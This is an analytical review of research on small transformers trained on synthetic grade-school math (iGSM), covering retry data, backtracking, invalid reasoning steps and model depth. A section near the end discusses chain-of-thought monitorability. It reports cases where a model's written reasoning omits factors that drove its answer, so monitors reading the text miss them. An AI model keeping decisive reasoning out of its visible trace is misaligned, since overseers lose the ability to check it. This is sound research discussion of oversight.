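Every model in the comparison trained on the same number of tokens. Because wrong starts make solutions longer, models with a higher p saw fewer problems. Ye and colleagues also kept the learning rate that had worked best for error-free data, which if anything favors the error-free model. The table's average covers all the tests, including short, longer and re-asked problems. The other columns show the longest problems of each kind.

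| p | Average | Medium, 23 operations, question-last | Medium, 23 operations, question-first | Hard, 32 operations, question-last | Hard, 32 operations, question-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no errors) | 91.8 | 77.7 | 78.3 | 84.0 | 85.3 |
| 0.05 | 93.3 | 83.9 | 78.8 | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 90.6 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| 0.2 | 96.2 | 91.6 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 92.1 |
| 0.4 | 96.4 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 94.8 | 89.3 |
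| 0.5 | 97.5 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |

At 23 operations in the medium question-last setting, training with p = 0.5 removes about 70% of the failures. By the earlier calculation, the error rate falls from one in about 90 operations to one in about 350. That is still several times the rate at 15 operations, so the model continues to get worse beyond its training range, but much more slowly.

Each figure is again the best of four results. Small differences between neighboring rows, such as the dip at p = 0.4 in two of the columns, are probably noise. The overall trend holds in all four columns and is far too large to be noise.

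No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment, though. Puduppully and colleagues reran only the error-free training, and their models scored much lower on long problems than the originals. Retry data might help these weaker models even more, since they have more room to improve. Part of the 2024 gain might also depend on whatever made the original models so much better and more consistent.

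Ye and colleagues also tested excluding the mistakes from the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Normally, every token in the training text counts toward the loss. With label masking, the wrong names stay in the text as context but don't count. Masking made almost no difference. At p = 0.5, the average was 97.7% with masking and 97.5% without it, and at p = 0.1 it was 94.8% with masking and 94.9% without it.

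The models also rarely repeat the mistakes in their training data. At p = 0.2, a model uses the back marker fewer than 0.3 times per problem, even on long problems, although a 20-line training solution contains about five wrong starts. This happens because the wrong starts are spread over many names. If two quantities are ready and eight aren't, each correct name has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%, even at p = 0.5, so a model that favors probable tokens writes a correct one.

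At p = 0.5, the average rises to between two and four retries per problem. The manatee table suggests that this happens because few possible wrong starts are left near the end of a solution, so each one becomes more probable. Before the fourth manatee line, only one is left, and at p = 0.5 it is as likely as the correct step. Masking reduces these unneeded retries, which is the main reason to use it.

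On ordinary problems, models trained with retry data still compute about 0.00 unneeded quantities per correct solution, not counting abandoned starts. On re-asked problems, the hard question-last model averages 0.36 without retry data and 0.40 at p = 0.5, so retry data doesn't remove the extra steps there. This would be expected if the extra steps come from misjudging what the question needs, because retry data contains no examples of taking back a step that could be computed but wasn't needed.

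### Adding the skill after pretraining

Most people who want a better model start from one that someone else has trained. To imitate this, Ye and colleagues took models pretrained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned them on retry data with p = 0.2. They mostly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that takes little compute. It freezes the original weights and trains a small adjustment to some of them. The rank limits how many independent directions the adjustment can have. They tried ranks from 4 to 256 for two of the attention matrices, and twice that rank for the embedding.

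| Training | Average | Medium, 23 operations, question-last |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining without errors | 91.8 | 77.7 |
| then LoRA, rank 4 | 85.2 | 63.3 |
| then LoRA, rank 4, errors masked | 90.5 | 74.3 |
| then LoRA, rank 256 | 91.8 | 78.8 |
| then LoRA, rank 256, errors masked | 92.7 | 79.1 |
| then full fine-tuning | 96.9 | 88.3 |
| Pretraining on retry data | 96.2 | 91.6 |

At low ranks, fine-tuning made the models worse, and at high ranks it left them roughly where they had started. Masking matters in fine-tuning, unlike in pretraining. The medium models saw as many tokens in fine-tuning as in pretraining, so a lack of data doesn't explain the failure.

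Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, does work, but it took as many tokens as pretraining, doubling the model's total training. A model trained on retry data from the start for the same total length does about equally well. Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting errors is a very different skill from error-free reasoning, whereas detecting them needs almost no extra training. They strongly discourage teaching correction by fine-tuning and recommend putting mistakes and corrections into the pretraining data.

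The evidence doesn't fully support the advice. The researchers describe rank 256 as almost equivalent to full fine-tuning, since the vectors have only 768 numbers. But LoRA in this experiment changed only the attention and embedding matrices, not the other weights, such as those that process each vector separately after attention. The five-point gap between the two methods could come from leaving those weights unchanged, in which case the result would reflect where LoRA was applied. The experiments also don't show how much retry data full fine-tuning needs. If a tenth of the tokens were enough, fine-tuning would be a practical way to add the skill.

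*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2025 paper on training models to search for solutions, reaches a similar judgement from reading this literature. It concludes that the effects of backtracking data appear weak after ordinary fine-tuning and grow considerably with later reinforcement learning.

### Fake mistakes

In iGSM, the dependency graph shows which quantities can't be computed yet. Real math solutions don't come with such a graph, so real mistakes are hard to produce for them. Part 2.2 therefore tests two substitutes that are easier to make. The first inserts a quantity from a later line of the same solution as a wrong start, which a simple program can do without understanding the problem. The second inserts any quantity from the problem text that the solution hasn't yet mentioned, including unneeded ones. The table gives the average accuracy over all tests, and the model trained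 without errors again scores 91.8%.

| p | Real mistakes | Quantity from a later line | Any quantity not yet mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 95.5 | 92.6 |
| 0.2 | 96.2 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| 0.5 | 97.5 | 74.6 | 88.9 |

Using quantities from later lines as mistakes works about as well as using real mistakes up to p = 0.2. On medium question-last problems with 23 operations, it raises accuracy from 77.7% to 90.1% at p = 0.1 and 91.0% at p = 0.2. At p = 0.5, accuracy on the same problems drops to 61.1%, or 43.9% with masking. At each method's best setting, quantities from later lines give about two thirds of the average gain from real mistakes.

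The fake mistakes are sometimes correct steps. This can't happen in the manatee problem, because no later quantity can be computed early. But most larger problems allow several orders, so the back marker can follow a correct step. At a low p this adds a little noise to the data, but at p = 0.5 the data marks many correct steps as mistakes, and the model probably learns to back out of them.

The second substitute was supposed to teach the model to avoid unneeded quantities as well, since it marks the walruses as a mistake. But it gives the smallest gains when p is low and doesn't clearly reduce extra steps on re-asked problems.

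Ye and colleagues suggest that other models could rewrite real solutions to include such mistakes. *RetrySQL* (2025) applies retry data to turning questions into database queries. According to the paper, earlier work showed that retry data helps only when a model also follows reasoning steps, which the training set lacked. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o write the steps, then checked a random sample of 100 and found no errors.

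### Why wrong steps could help

One explanation is that the model still makes mistakes but now takes them back. The low number of retries doesn't rule this out. At p = 0.2, accuracy at 23 operations rises by about 14 points, and an average of up to 0.3 retries per problem would be enough to account for that if the retries came at the right moments. The models typically retry much more often in solutions that still end up wrong, so use of the back marker does seem to increase with difficulty.

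Another explanation is that the model makes fewer mistakes to begin with. Error-free data doesn't distinguish quantities that weren't ready at a given point from those that were ready but defined later. Retry data directly labels thousands of unready quantities, and to predict the back marker, a model has to check the inputs of the quantity just named. Training that check could also improve the model's choice of which quantity to name. The success of fake mistakes fits this explanation, because they crudely train the model not to skip ahead.

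Ye and colleagues don't determine whether the gain comes from recovering after mistakes or from making better first choices. A simple test would be to forbid the back marker while the model writes its solutions. If accuracy at 23 operations fell back to about 78%, the gain would come from recovery. If it stayed above 90%, the gain would come from better first choices.

Some evidence from another setting suggests that training on reflections can improve first choices. *First Try Matters* (2025) fine-tunes models on reasoning written by the model Qwen3-8B, varying the share of solutions that correct a wrong answer, rather than confirm a right one, from 0% to 100%. The five resulting models had similar accuracy. Training on these reflections mainly raised the share of correct first answers and did little to improve correction. But these models had already learned mathematics from internet text,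 and their reflections come after a complete answer, whereas an iGSM retry interrupts a single line.

The experiments provide more evidence against some explanations of the benefit than for any particular one. Imitating the mistakes isn't what helps, because masked models never train on producing them and do just as well. Random second attempts aren't enough either, as the results for beam search and retry upon regret show. What comes before the back marker clearly matters more than the length of the text. At p = 0.5, retry solutions contain about twice as many line openings as error-free ones, which might prepare a model for longer solutions, but fake mistakes also lengthen the text and do great harm at the same p.

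A self-driving system that has learned only from perfect driving doesn't know what to do once it has drifted out of its lane, so engineers deliberately knock the simulated car off course and train the system to steer back. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) does something similar inside a network, randomly corrupting some of the values that the model carries from one round of computation to the next during training. The model has to find and repair these values to do well. This method seems less suited to iGSM, since an abandoned start leaves all the computed values intact.

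### When injected errors don't help

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) applied the robotics idea to small pretrained models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. They fine-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. One fifth of the training solutions contained one to four wrong steps, each followed by a sentence acknowledging the mistake and then the correct step. As in the masked version of retry data, the wrong steps didn't count toward the loss.

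The gains in multiplication were under 5 points. In Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained about 10 points and Gemma gained nothing. The models had learned to correct the injected errors but often failed to correct errors of the kind they would make themselves. To measure this, Wu and colleagues cut off a solution right after its first error and let the model continue. On Sudoku, Qwen recognized 94% of the injected errors but only 8% of those that an ordinary fine-tuned version of the same model had made. On multiplication, it recognized 78% of these natural errors and corrected 40%, compared with 100% and 99% for injected ones.

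Wu and colleagues tested whether the injected errors were realistic for multiplication. They took 100 natural errors from each model and drew 10,000 injected errors at the same place in each solution. Between 95% and 99% of the natural errors appeared, digit for digit, among the draws. They conclude that injecting the errors a model naturally makes isn't enough, because its own mistakes depend on the context in which it makes them.

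They also considered whether checking a multiplication step is as hard as doing it. They chose Sudoku because checking a move there is much easier than finding one, but the method still helped little. Models sometimes recognized a mistake without fixing it. Wu and colleagues write that in these cases the model almost always repeats the wrong step, though they report a lower figure for Qwen on multiplication, 25% of all its failures to correct.

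iGSM mistakes may be easier to fix for this reason. After a wrong start, the model has to choose a different quantity, and the back marker tells it which one to avoid. After a wrong sum, it has to add the same two numbers again with the same weights, and the most probable result is the one it just gave. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the studies differ in other ways. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned for 10,000 steps of four sequences each, while the medium iGSM model trained from scratch on about 51 million sequences. Their result therefore agrees with Part 2.2 about fine-tuning and says little about pretraining.

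*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports a smaller pilot whose results are consistent with theirs. It trained two Qwen3 models on corrections verified by a checker. The models became better at predicting corrections they hadn't seen, but didn't reliably recover from errors more often. The test had only 20 to 25 held-out questions, and the models already got 86% to 92% right before this training, so an improvement would have been hard to see.

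By contrast, *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) reports success with transformers of 1 to 16 million weights that check their own steps. The best 4-million-weight model matched OpenAI's o3-mini on full-size Sudoku, and the best 16-million-weight model beat DeepSeek-R1 at multiplication within its training range. These results are striking for such small models, but comparing them with general-purpose models mostly shows the value of training on one task, not how much the checking added.

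### Learning to search from scratch

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues ran the closest parallel to the iGSM experiments in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025). They trained small models from random weights on Sudoku and on Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For each game, one model learned from the records of a search program that tries paths and goes back when it hits a dead end. The other learned from only the successful paths in those records.

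They then gave both models the same amount of computation at test time. The backtracking model wrote one long search, while the direct model wrote many separate short solutions, only one of which had to be correct. The backtracking model did better on Sudoku and worse on Countdown.

The comparison is tougher than the one in Part 2.2, where both kinds of model get a single solution. It also depends on being able to identify the correct attempt. This is easy in both games, since anyone can check a finished Sudoku, but a grade-school problem has no such check.

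Qin and colleagues attribute the backtracking model's failure on Countdown partly to its training, because a model that learns from search records copies the search's inefficiencies. The search program solved only 57% of the training games within its limits, and the backtracking model made many mistakes on the same games as the program. The direct model developed its own strategy and usually needed fewer than ten attempts. Increasing model size from 3 million to 144 million weights helped the direct model but not the backtracking one, which was already close to the level of its training data. On Sudoku, where the program solved about 98% of the puzzles, both models improved with size.

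The other reason is that writing out every step of the search may discourage the model from working out steps internally. When the researchers removed one intermediate step from the records, the backtracking model became about as good as the direct one. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies also helped, but not enough to beat the direct model.

Neither problem arises much with iGSM retry data, which contains almost no search and so can't teach a bad search strategy. An abandoned start adds only a few words and never leads down a wrong branch, and without these starts the solution is already the shortest one. An iGSM model can also determine from the text whether a quantity is ready to compute, while a Countdown player usually has to try a path to see where it leads.

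Qin and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit of written mistakes depends on the task. In their analysis, backtracking helps on problems with deep search trees, such as Sudoku. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) finds a similar pattern in pretrained Qwen and Llama models trained first on solutions with a set number of wrong turns and then with reinforcement learning. One wrong turn per solution worked best for Countdown. For Sudoku, a Llama model did much better with ten than with one or five. On Arc 1D, a set of simple pattern puzzles and the easiest of the three tasks, models generally did worse when their training solutions contained any wrong turns.

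## Correct answers reached through invalid written steps

*Physics of Language Models* counts a right answer that follows a wrong step as a failure, just like a wrong answer. Its accuracy figures for iGSM, including those for models trained on retry data, therefore don't show how often models reach right answers through wrong steps. Puduppully and colleagues scored the answer and the steps separately, and found that on problems longer than those in training, one was often right when the other was wrong.

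### What the step checker tests

The checker described earlier marks a solution as valid if every line uses exactly the inputs that the dependency graph prescribes, the arithmetic is right, every letter is defined before it is used, and the last line defines the quantity in the question.

The checker tests whether a line uses the right quantities but ignores how the line combines them, so one printed solution passes every test with a wrong total. An enclosure has 2 geckos with 6 bones each, 7 crocodiles with 0 bones each and 1 lizard with 8 bones, which makes 20 bones. The model swapped the bone counts of the crocodiles and the lizard and got 2 × 6 + 7 × 8 + 1 × 0 = 68, or 22 modulo 23.

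Mispairings like this explain all 20 wrong answers that had valid solutions at 15 operations, and 124 of the 132 at 20 operations. Some wrong pairings presumably give the right total by chance, so the counts of invalid solutions below are probably a little low.

### How often right answers come with wrong steps

Puduppully and colleagues tested run A, their main model, which was trained only on valid, minimal solutions. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

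| Operations | Correct answers (of 4,096) | Of these, with an invalid solution | Share of correct answers | Share of all invalid solutions that reach the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% | 41% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% | 32% |
| 21 | 3,185 | 397 | 12.5% | 33% |
| 22 | 2,776 | 595 | 21.4% | 34% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% | 32% |

Within the training range, correct answers almost always come with correct steps. On problems with 23 operations, nearly one in three correct answers comes with an invalid solution. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that a correct answer becomes weaker evidence of a valid derivation as problems get longer.

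The last column shows that from 20 operations on, about a third of invalid solutions reach the correct answer, regardless of length. (The 41% at 15 operations comes from only 49 invalid solutions.) The model makes more mistakes on longer problems, which helps explain why invalid solutions make up a larger share of the correct answers.

The 31.6% therefore depends on how badly the model does at 23 operations, and run A did much worse than the 2024 models. If a third of the 2024 models' invalid solutions also reached the correct answer, only about 9% of their correct answers at that length would have invalid steps. This estimate is rough because the 2024 figures include only the strict score.

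In the rerun, the share of correct answers that came with a valid solution varied less between runs than accuracy did. At 23 operations, it was 68% in runs A and B and 71% in run C.

Someone who reads the solution without the problem can catch some of these failures, such as a line that makes no sense or a letter that was never given a value. At 15 operations, 95% of the invalid solutions with correct answers pass every check of this kind, compared with 78% at 20 operations and 51% at 23. Of the 384 invalid solutions with correct answers at 23 operations, 377 use the wrong inputs somewhere. Puduppully and colleagues list no arithmetic errors among the invalid solutions with correct answers at any length, which fits the earlier argument that the model has no trouble with arithmetic.

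The other 366 invalid solutions at 23 operations break the format or misuse letters. In one, the model defines a lowercase u and later uses an undefined capital U. Such errors are rare at 15 operations, so the model seems to have more trouble keeping its notation consistent on long problems, as well as following the problem itself.

### How a wrong step can lead to the right answer

In 234 of the 377 solutions with wrong inputs, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one, or the line still gave the same result. In the manatee problem, for example, a solution could confuse the number of manatees with the number of glands, since both are 21.

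In another 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. For example, if the manatee problem gave each marsh 5 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, instead of 3 more, the marsh would have 5 + 18 = 23 manatees, which is 0 modulo 23. It would then have 0 organs no matter what number the solution gave for the organs in one manatee.

In 20 cases, the model carried the wrong value through to the end but still got the correct answer. One problem asks for 9 times the difference between two numbers, where the first is always 5 more than the second. The model got 15 for the second number instead of 6, but the difference was still 5, so the answer was 22 (45 mod 23) either way. In the last four cases, the model never used the wrong value again.

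Arithmetic modulo 23 makes the two most common routes to a correct answer through invalid steps much easier, because with only 23 possible values, different quantities often coincide and zeros spread through the calculation. Puduppully and colleagues argue that the simplicity of iGSM makes the failures harder to dismiss. This is true of the wrong steps, but the simple arithmetic also lets many invalid solutions reach correct answers that they would miss with ordinary numbers. Repeating the test with a larger modulus would show how many.

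Models also reach correct answers through invalid steps where the arithmetic is normal. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with a correct answer, 24 (about one in six) contained a genuine reasoning error. These labels are less certain than the checker's, because reviewers often disagreed and the lead author settled 16 of the 24. The researchers also asked eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, to look for errors. Telling these models the correct answer helped them catch errors in solutions with wrong answers, but the researchers found no evidence that it helped with the 24.

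### Training on solutions that don't fit the problem

Puduppully and colleagues also corrupted the training solutions, leaving the problems and answers intact. They first paired each problem with the written solution to an unrelated one. The trained model never wrote a valid solution, but it still answered 82% of in-distribution problems correctly. Accuracy was about the same (81%) when the unrelated solutions had the right number of operations.

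In one test problem, a bass has 11 of one type of bone, a shark has the same number of another type, and the question is how many bones the shark has. The model wrote three lines about canned peas, canned broth and chicken wings, all with the value 0, and then correctly answered 11. For a problem about lizards, it wrote almost the same three lines and again answered correctly. In training, the problems and solutions carried no information about each other, so the model probably learned to write the most typical solution.

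Accuracy averaged 82% but fell steeply as problems got longer. The average is high because most training and test problems are short. The model answered nearly all problems with up to four operations correctly, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. On longer problems, it did hardly better than always answering 0. A model trained to write only the answer did better in distribution, at 88%, so the irrelevant solutions, which Puduppully and colleagues call "pure ritual", seem not to have helped.

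The second experiment shuffled the tokens in the first part of each solution and left the rest intact. For the manatee problem, the 30% setting shuffles the first two of the five lines. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training solutions | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences jumbled | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
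| First 30% | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| First 75% | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| From another problem | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

Jumbling 10% of the sentences does not reduce accuracy, even on longer problems. At 30%, the model is still far more accurate on 15-operation problems than the model trained on other problems' solutions, and a second training run gave a similar 69.4%. At 50%, that advantage disappears on longer problems. At 75% and above, the models usually don't finish their solutions to longer problems, so they score below the 15% baseline.

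None of these models wrote a solution that passed the checker, but any solution that opens with a jumble fails automatically. The jumble can still be useful. In one printed solution, it contains the letters B and K and the numbers 13 and 22, and the readable lines that follow correctly use B as 13 and K as 22. In another, the model takes a wrong value from the jumble and carries the mistake through to the answer. The jumble seems to work as untidy notes that supply the inputs for later lines. The first lines of a solution are also often the easiest, because many only copy a number from the problem.

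Two other papers report similar results with correct and corrupted solutions. In *Beyond Semantics*, the maze study mentioned earlier, Valmeekam (2025) found that even models trained only on correct solutions sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct answer. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports a question-answering experiment in which fine-tuning on incorrect steps with correct answers beat fine-tuning on correct steps. Both papers share authors with the iGSM rerun, so the three results are not fully independent.

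### Useful, valid and faithful solutions

A written solution is useful if writing it helps the model reach the answer, valid if every step follows from the problem, and faithful if it records the computation that produced the answer. Puduppully and colleagues measured usefulness by comparing the accuracy of models trained on different solutions, and they measured validity with the checker. They state that they did not measure faithfulness.

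A solution can have any of these properties without the others. The solutions that start with a jumble are useful but invalid. The normal model writes a valid solution to a four-operation problem but may not need it, since the model that writes about canned peas also gets nearly all such problems right. A line with the wrong input can faithfully record a mistake if the model did use that input.

To show faithfulness, researchers have to look inside the model. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, count a step as faithful only if the hidden states encode its content and this encoding affects the output. They tested a DeepSeek model that looks for security flaws in code. Neutralizing the part of its hidden states linked to identifying a flaw changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while neutralizing random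 directions changed it in 5 to 11. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, and there is not yet even this much for iGSM models.

Puduppully and colleagues accept that a model may do useful reasoning internally while it writes an invalid solution. They don't dispute that reading a model's solutions can help catch bad behavior. Because their models are small and their data artificial, they don't extend the results directly to the largest models. They claim that solutions that are reliable on familiar problems may not be reliable on harder ones, and the results support this for iGSM.

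Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give the strongest reply in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. In a transformer, a result from a late layer can return to the early layers only as written text. A long enough chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the written solution, which makes the solution worth reading even if it is incomplete. The iGSM results fit this argument, because models without a relevant solution do no better than guessing on long problems. Puduppully and colleagues agree, but answer that a necessary solution can still be wrong.

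This answer does little to weaken the case for reading solutions. When a line uses the wrong input, the error is visible in the text, and the checker finds it by comparing the text with the problem, as a person could. The experiment does, however, show that a correct answer is not enough reason to assume that the steps were right.

Some solutions seem to leave out part of the computation, though. In one, the model needs to multiply by the number of organs in a woodpecker, which is 0, but it never worked out that number in writing. It writes the letter that stands for a different number, 13, but substitutes 0. It either found the 0 without writing it down or guessed the most common value. Puduppully and colleagues don't count how often this happens.

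Korbak and colleagues themselves warn that relevant reasoning can stay out of the text. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found an example in medical diagnosis, reported in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that the model couldn't have reached without written reasoning, but the reasoning almost never mentioned it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an omission alone doesn't make such a solution unfaithful, since no step-by-step text could include everything that a network computes. That seems right as a matter of definition, but it doesn't much help someone who needs to know whether the patient's sex affected the diagnosis.

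## Depth, width and the length of reasoning

If a model has to search for its next step within a fixed number of layers, without writing anything down, its depth should limit how far ahead it can plan. Ye and colleagues tested this in Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* by training GPT-2 models of ten shapes.

### Ten shapes of model

The models have 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20 layers. At each depth, Ye and colleagues trained one model of about the standard size and another about twice as large. They made the shallower models wider to keep each of the two sizes similar across depths. The table gives the average accuracy over 26 tests, which cover both difficulty settings, both question positions and lengths up to 32 operations.

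| Layers | Width (smaller size) | Average accuracy | Width (larger size) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,344 | 72.2 | 1,920 | 68.6 |
| 8 | 960 | 90.3 | 1,344 | 91.3 |
| 12 | 768 | 91.9 | 1,088 | 92.1 |
| 16 | 640 | 92.5 | 960 | 95.0 |
| 20 | 576 | 94.0 | 832 | 94.7 |

(The paper's introduction mentions a 16-layer model with a width of 576, but its list of configurations gives that width to the 20-layer model.)

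Most of the gain from adding layers comes between 4 and 8 layers, about 18 points at the smaller size and 23 at the larger. Going from 8 layers to 20 adds less than four points at either size, nearly all of it on long problems. On medium question-last problems with 15 operations, the smaller models with 8 and 20 layers score 98.8% and 99.8%. With 23 operations, they score 76.8% and 86.3%. The gain also varies with the format, and the same two models score 78.7% and 80.4% when the question comes first.

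In the table, the smaller 8-layer model has a width of 960 and averages 90.3%. Doubling its weights by adding eight more layers of the same width raises the average to 95.0%, while doubling them by widening the existing layers raises it only to 91.3%. For this kind of problem, adding layers helps much more than widening them. By contrast, Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which only total size mattered for storing and retrieving facts, even in models with two layers.

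Among the 4-layer models, the one with a width of 1,920 does worse than the one with a width of 1,344, although a wider network can compute anything a narrower one can. Ye and colleagues list the same peak learning rate for all their iGSM pretraining and report no tuning for each model shape, so the widest models may have trained badly. This could explain some of the 20-point gap between 4 and 8 layers, but probably not most of it.

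The smaller differences further down the table are less certain. Each score is again the best of four results, and the 2026 rerun showed how much two models trained with the same recipe can differ. But an average over 26 tests is steadier than a single test, and accuracy rises with depth at almost every step. I consider the jump from 4 to 8 layers established for this recipe and the rise from 8 to 20 likely.

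Putting the question first helps the shallow models far more than the deep ones. On hard problems, moving the question from last to first raises the larger 4-layer model's score from 71.7% to 92.1% at 21 operations and from 27.3% to 53.2% at 32. For the larger 12-layer model, the change makes almost no difference at 21 operations and lowers the score at 32. This fits the earlier explanation that a question-first model can search while it reads, which a 4-layer model needs to do but a 12-layer model mostly doesn't.

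### Following the search through the layers

To see why depth helps, Ye and colleagues trained the necessity probe again, this time on the hidden states of every layer instead of only the last. They tested at least 73,728 problem-quantity pairs for each model and grouped the necessary quantities by the number of arrows, from one to eight, between them and the question.

In the early layers, the probe is good at recognising quantities close to the question, and in later layers it also recognises those further away. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model searches backwards from the question, layer by layer.

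The question in the manatee problem is how many organs a salt marsh has. The manatees per marsh and the organs per manatee are one arrow away. The ilea and the salivary glands are two arrows away, since both go into the organs per manatee. If the model searches as the probe suggests, its early layers would find the first two quantities, and somewhat later layers would find the ilea and glands. No layer would reach the walruses. A hard problem can have a chain of eight arrows, and the far end would show up only in the late layers.

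Question-last models need many layers even though they work out which quantities depend on which before they read the question, because attention in a given layer can read only what the layer below has produced at earlier positions. If the model needs ten layers to work out that the organs per marsh depend on some distant quantity, later tokens can use this result only from the eleventh layer on. Starting early spreads the work over more positions but doesn't allow more steps in sequence.

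The layer-by-layer evidence has a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. All the quantities in this test are necessary, so the right answer is always yes, and a probe that became more likely to output yes in later layers would also look more accurate there. That bias doesn't as easily explain why the probe detects nearby quantities in earlier layers, but a superficial cue could contribute. The question and the phrase for manatees per marsh both name the salt marsh, while the phrases for ilea and glands don't. Accuracy on unneeded quantities at each layer would show how much of the pattern is real search.

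### Two limits and an objection

Ye and colleagues note a limit to their claim: a model wouldn't need the depth if it wrote out the backward search. In the manatee problem, it could start with the organs per marsh, write that this number depends on the manatees per marsh and the organs per manatee, then that the organs per manatee depend on the ilea and the glands, and so on. Each line would need only one lookup, and the next could build on what was already written. They didn't train a model on solutions like this, but the reasoning is sound. They add that ordinary math solutions often leave out such planning.

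The second limit is that a search of t steps doesn't need t layers. One layer may be able to do several steps, perhaps less accurately as their number grows. Ye and colleagues give no formula relating depth to the number of steps because the relation depends heavily on the data.

Davis argues that the two limits "entirely vitiate" the claim for the way people actually use language models, and he sees nothing of interest in what is left. He thinks the claim would be startling if it were true, because it would seem to imply that a transformer of fixed depth can't write anything that needs a long chain of reasoning, such as a proof or a legal brief.

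Depth seems to limit the steps a model takes without writing them down, rather than the length of its written solution. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, 12-layer models solve most problems that require 32 operations, because the text passes through all the layers again for every line they write. A proof has most of its steps written out, so the limit probably doesn't apply to its length.

The first limit matters in practice because a model that writes out its planning can escape the restriction. The second limit means there is no prediction of how many layers a given problem needs, so the claim that longer searches "may require deeper models" is hard to disprove. Neither limit changes the measured result. On problems whose solutions omit the planning, 8-layer models beat 4-layer models of similar size by about 20 points, which contradicts the view that only size matters.

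### How many layers a search needs

The second limit can be made more precise, because a chain can be followed much faster than one arrow at a time. Suppose each quantity starts with a list of its direct inputs. Each round extends every list by adding the lists of the quantities already on it. After one round, a list covers everything up to two arrows away, after two rounds four, and after three rounds eight. In general, a search over a distance d takes about log₂ d rounds, so a chain of 32 arrows takes only five.

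*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) reports small models that come close to this or beat it. It uses a task called p-hop induction, in which the model gets 256 letters drawn from an alphabet of four. Starting from the last letter, the model finds the previous place where the same letter occurs, moves to the letter just after it, and repeats this p times without writing anything down. A random guess is right 25% of the time.

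| Layers | 16 hops | 32 hops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.9 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 59.4 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 73.0 |
| 6 | 99.9 | 99.6 |

A six-layer model does 32 hops almost perfectly, so it can't be doing one hop per layer. A three-layer model does 16, more than it could if each layer doubled the number of hops. The small alphabet probably permits some shortcuts, since a one-layer model is right about half the time.

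Search in iGSM is harder than p-hop induction in two ways. A quantity can have up to four inputs, so the model has to store a growing set of names for it, while a p-hop position needs only one. The sentences also come in shuffled order, and a transformer can't look ahead. If the sentence about glands mentions manatees and the sentence about manatees comes later, the model can't work out at the first sentence what the manatees depend on. Some later position has to combine the two. In p-hop induction, a hop never leads forward in the text, so the information each position needs is always available to it.

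Even so, the doubling argument suggests that iGSM problems don't strictly require 12 or 20 layers. The deeper models may do better because they learn a workable search more easily or carry it out more reliably, even if a shallower model could also represent one.

### Reusing the same layers

When Ye and colleagues compare a deep model with a shallow one of the same size, the deep one has more steps in sequence, and each step also has its own weights. Looped transformers separate the number of steps from the number of distinct weights by sending the hidden states through the same block of layers several times before outputting a token. One layer looped eight times is as deep as an 8-layer model but has only an eighth of the layer weights.

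Saunshi and colleagues built their own version of iGSM to test this. Its problems are equations between symbols, without English, as Davis had asked. The arithmetic is modulo 7, so a random guess is right about 14% of the time, and no dependency graph is more than four levels deep. In the table, each row has a fixed number of layers with their own weights, and each column has a fixed total depth.

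| Layers with their own weights | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5 | 52.3 | 69.9 | 73.2 |
| 2 | – | 54.0 | 66.9 | 73.6 |
| 4 | – | – | 71.3 | 71.6 |
| 8 | – | – | – | 73.2 |

Accuracy rises steeply along the first row and barely changes down each column. A single layer used eight times does as well as eight separate layers. Saunshi and colleagues conclude that many reasoning problems need depth but not a large number of weights. This fits the idea of a search that repeats one simple operation, since the same layer can look up the inputs repeatedly.

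All the models in the table still fail often. The best scores about 74%, compared with 99% for Ye and colleagues' models on their own problems. The scores also flatten after a depth of four. This may be because the graphs have at most four levels, but the scores would look the same if the models were stuck for another reason.

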